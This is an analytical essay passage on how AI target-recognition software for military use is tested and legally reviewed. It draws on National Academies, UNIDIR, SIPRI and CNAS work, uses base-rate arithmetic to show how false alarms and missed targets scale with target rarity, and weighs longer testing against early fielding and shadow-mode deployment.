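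The best-known outside review of testing practice is *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, which the US National Academies published in 2023 at the Air Force's request. A committee of experts compared the Air Force's test methods with those of commercial industry and considered how AI can fail or be attacked in operation. It found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems, and recommended putting a senior official in charge of such testing. These findings are expert judgements about an organisation, and the committee did not measure how well any recogniser works. The written guidance has improved since then, with the publication of the manual and both guidebooks, but there is no public information on whether the tests have improved too.

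### Why lawyers need the same evidence

Research institutes outside the Pentagon that work on law and arms control have reached similar conclusions about data. In *Known Unknowns* (2021), written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Arthur Holland Michel argues that battlefield data will always vary more than the limited sample used to build and verify a system. Engineers can foresee that this will cause failures, but not exactly when or how. In a 2023 UNIDIR primer, Harry Deng describes synthetic data as a way to fill gaps in real data, but warns that it brings its own risks.

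In a 2025 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Laura Bruun and Marta Bo write that a system may misidentify some people or objects more often if its training data represent them poorly. This bias affects compliance with the rules that require armed forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take precautions in attack. An overall accuracy figure can hide it, as it would have hidden the poorly covered vehicle types in Shaya's experiment.

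Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before development and a further one before fielding.

A lawyer can't answer the question from error rates alone. The software described earlier detects 95 percent of targets and wrongly reports 1 percent of other objects as targets. Where there is one target for every ten other objects, about 90 percent of its reports are correct. In a town where one object in a thousand is a target, only about 9 percent are. An autonomous weapon that acted on those reports might be defensible in the first place and indiscriminate in the second, with the same test results. The reviewer therefore needs to know the intended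 setting and have evidence that the two error rates hold there, neither of which a benchmark from somewhere else provides.

### Whether to wait or to field early

The order to rewrite the directive has sharpened a disagreement about when such evidence must exist. The White House wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and encourages rapid experimentation, but it doesn't reject testing. Its memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside the intended conditions. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about any revision that speeds up fielding or compresses testing. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned of friendly fire and harm to civilians, and said that an opponent might deliberately trigger such incidents in hastily fielded systems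 because a host country might then close its bases or airspace to US forces.

The case for waiting is that recognition software can fail while reporting high confidence, as the Air Force's experimental recogniser did in 2021. Human review helps less than expected when targets are rare. Suppose a reviewer in the town checks the software's alarms from 100,000 objects, accepts all 95 correct ones and rejects 95 percent of the 999 false ones. About 50 false alarms still get through, so about a third of the approved targets are wrong. A tired reviewer who trusts the software will do worse.

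To make their case, supporters of broader testing before fielding would have to show that it predicts failures in use. They would need to compare several systems' test scores under each condition with their later results in the field. One overconfident recogniser is a good warning, but it doesn't show how many problems a longer test programme would have caught. Supporters would also need to account for the harm caused by delay, including the mistakes analysts make without the software.

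The argument for early fielding is that some of the relevant evidence exists only in the field, so peacetime testers can't get it by waiting at home. Nobody could have photographed a Russian tank in a drone cage before crews started building them, and a three-year test programme may certify software against vehicles that have since changed. Project Maven's reported accuracy in the Middle East improved markedly after about a week of updates. CNAS (2025) points out that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance and recommends revising the measures as development proceeds.

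The Maven figures show that software can adapt to a place, but that isn't enough to support the argument. Its supporters would have to show that updates help, or at least do no harm, in the next place the software is used. To do this, they would have to run each version on sealed images from several regions. They would also have to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

Missed targets are the biggest gap in the data from early fielding. Reviewers look at what the software reports, so they quickly find false alarms, which can go into the next training set. In the town example, the five missed targets are among 98,906 unreported objects. An auditor would have to check about 20,000 of these at random to expect to find one missed target. Without such audits, frequent updates could reduce false alarms while nobody notices that the software is also missing more tanks.

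A force can get much of the field data for software that assists analysts, without most of the risk, by running the recogniser on live video with its answers hidden. Analysts work as before, and their answers are later compared with the software's. The comparison doesn't reveal vehicles that both missed, so some audits are still necessary. This seems clearly better than waiting a long time or relying on the software immediately, at least for a first deployment. The method is harder to apply to a munition that selects its own target in the last seconds of flight, because there may be no analyst's answer to compare. Testers can fly the seeker over real terrain without a warhead, but they still need to know what was on the ground to learn whether it would attack the right vehicle.
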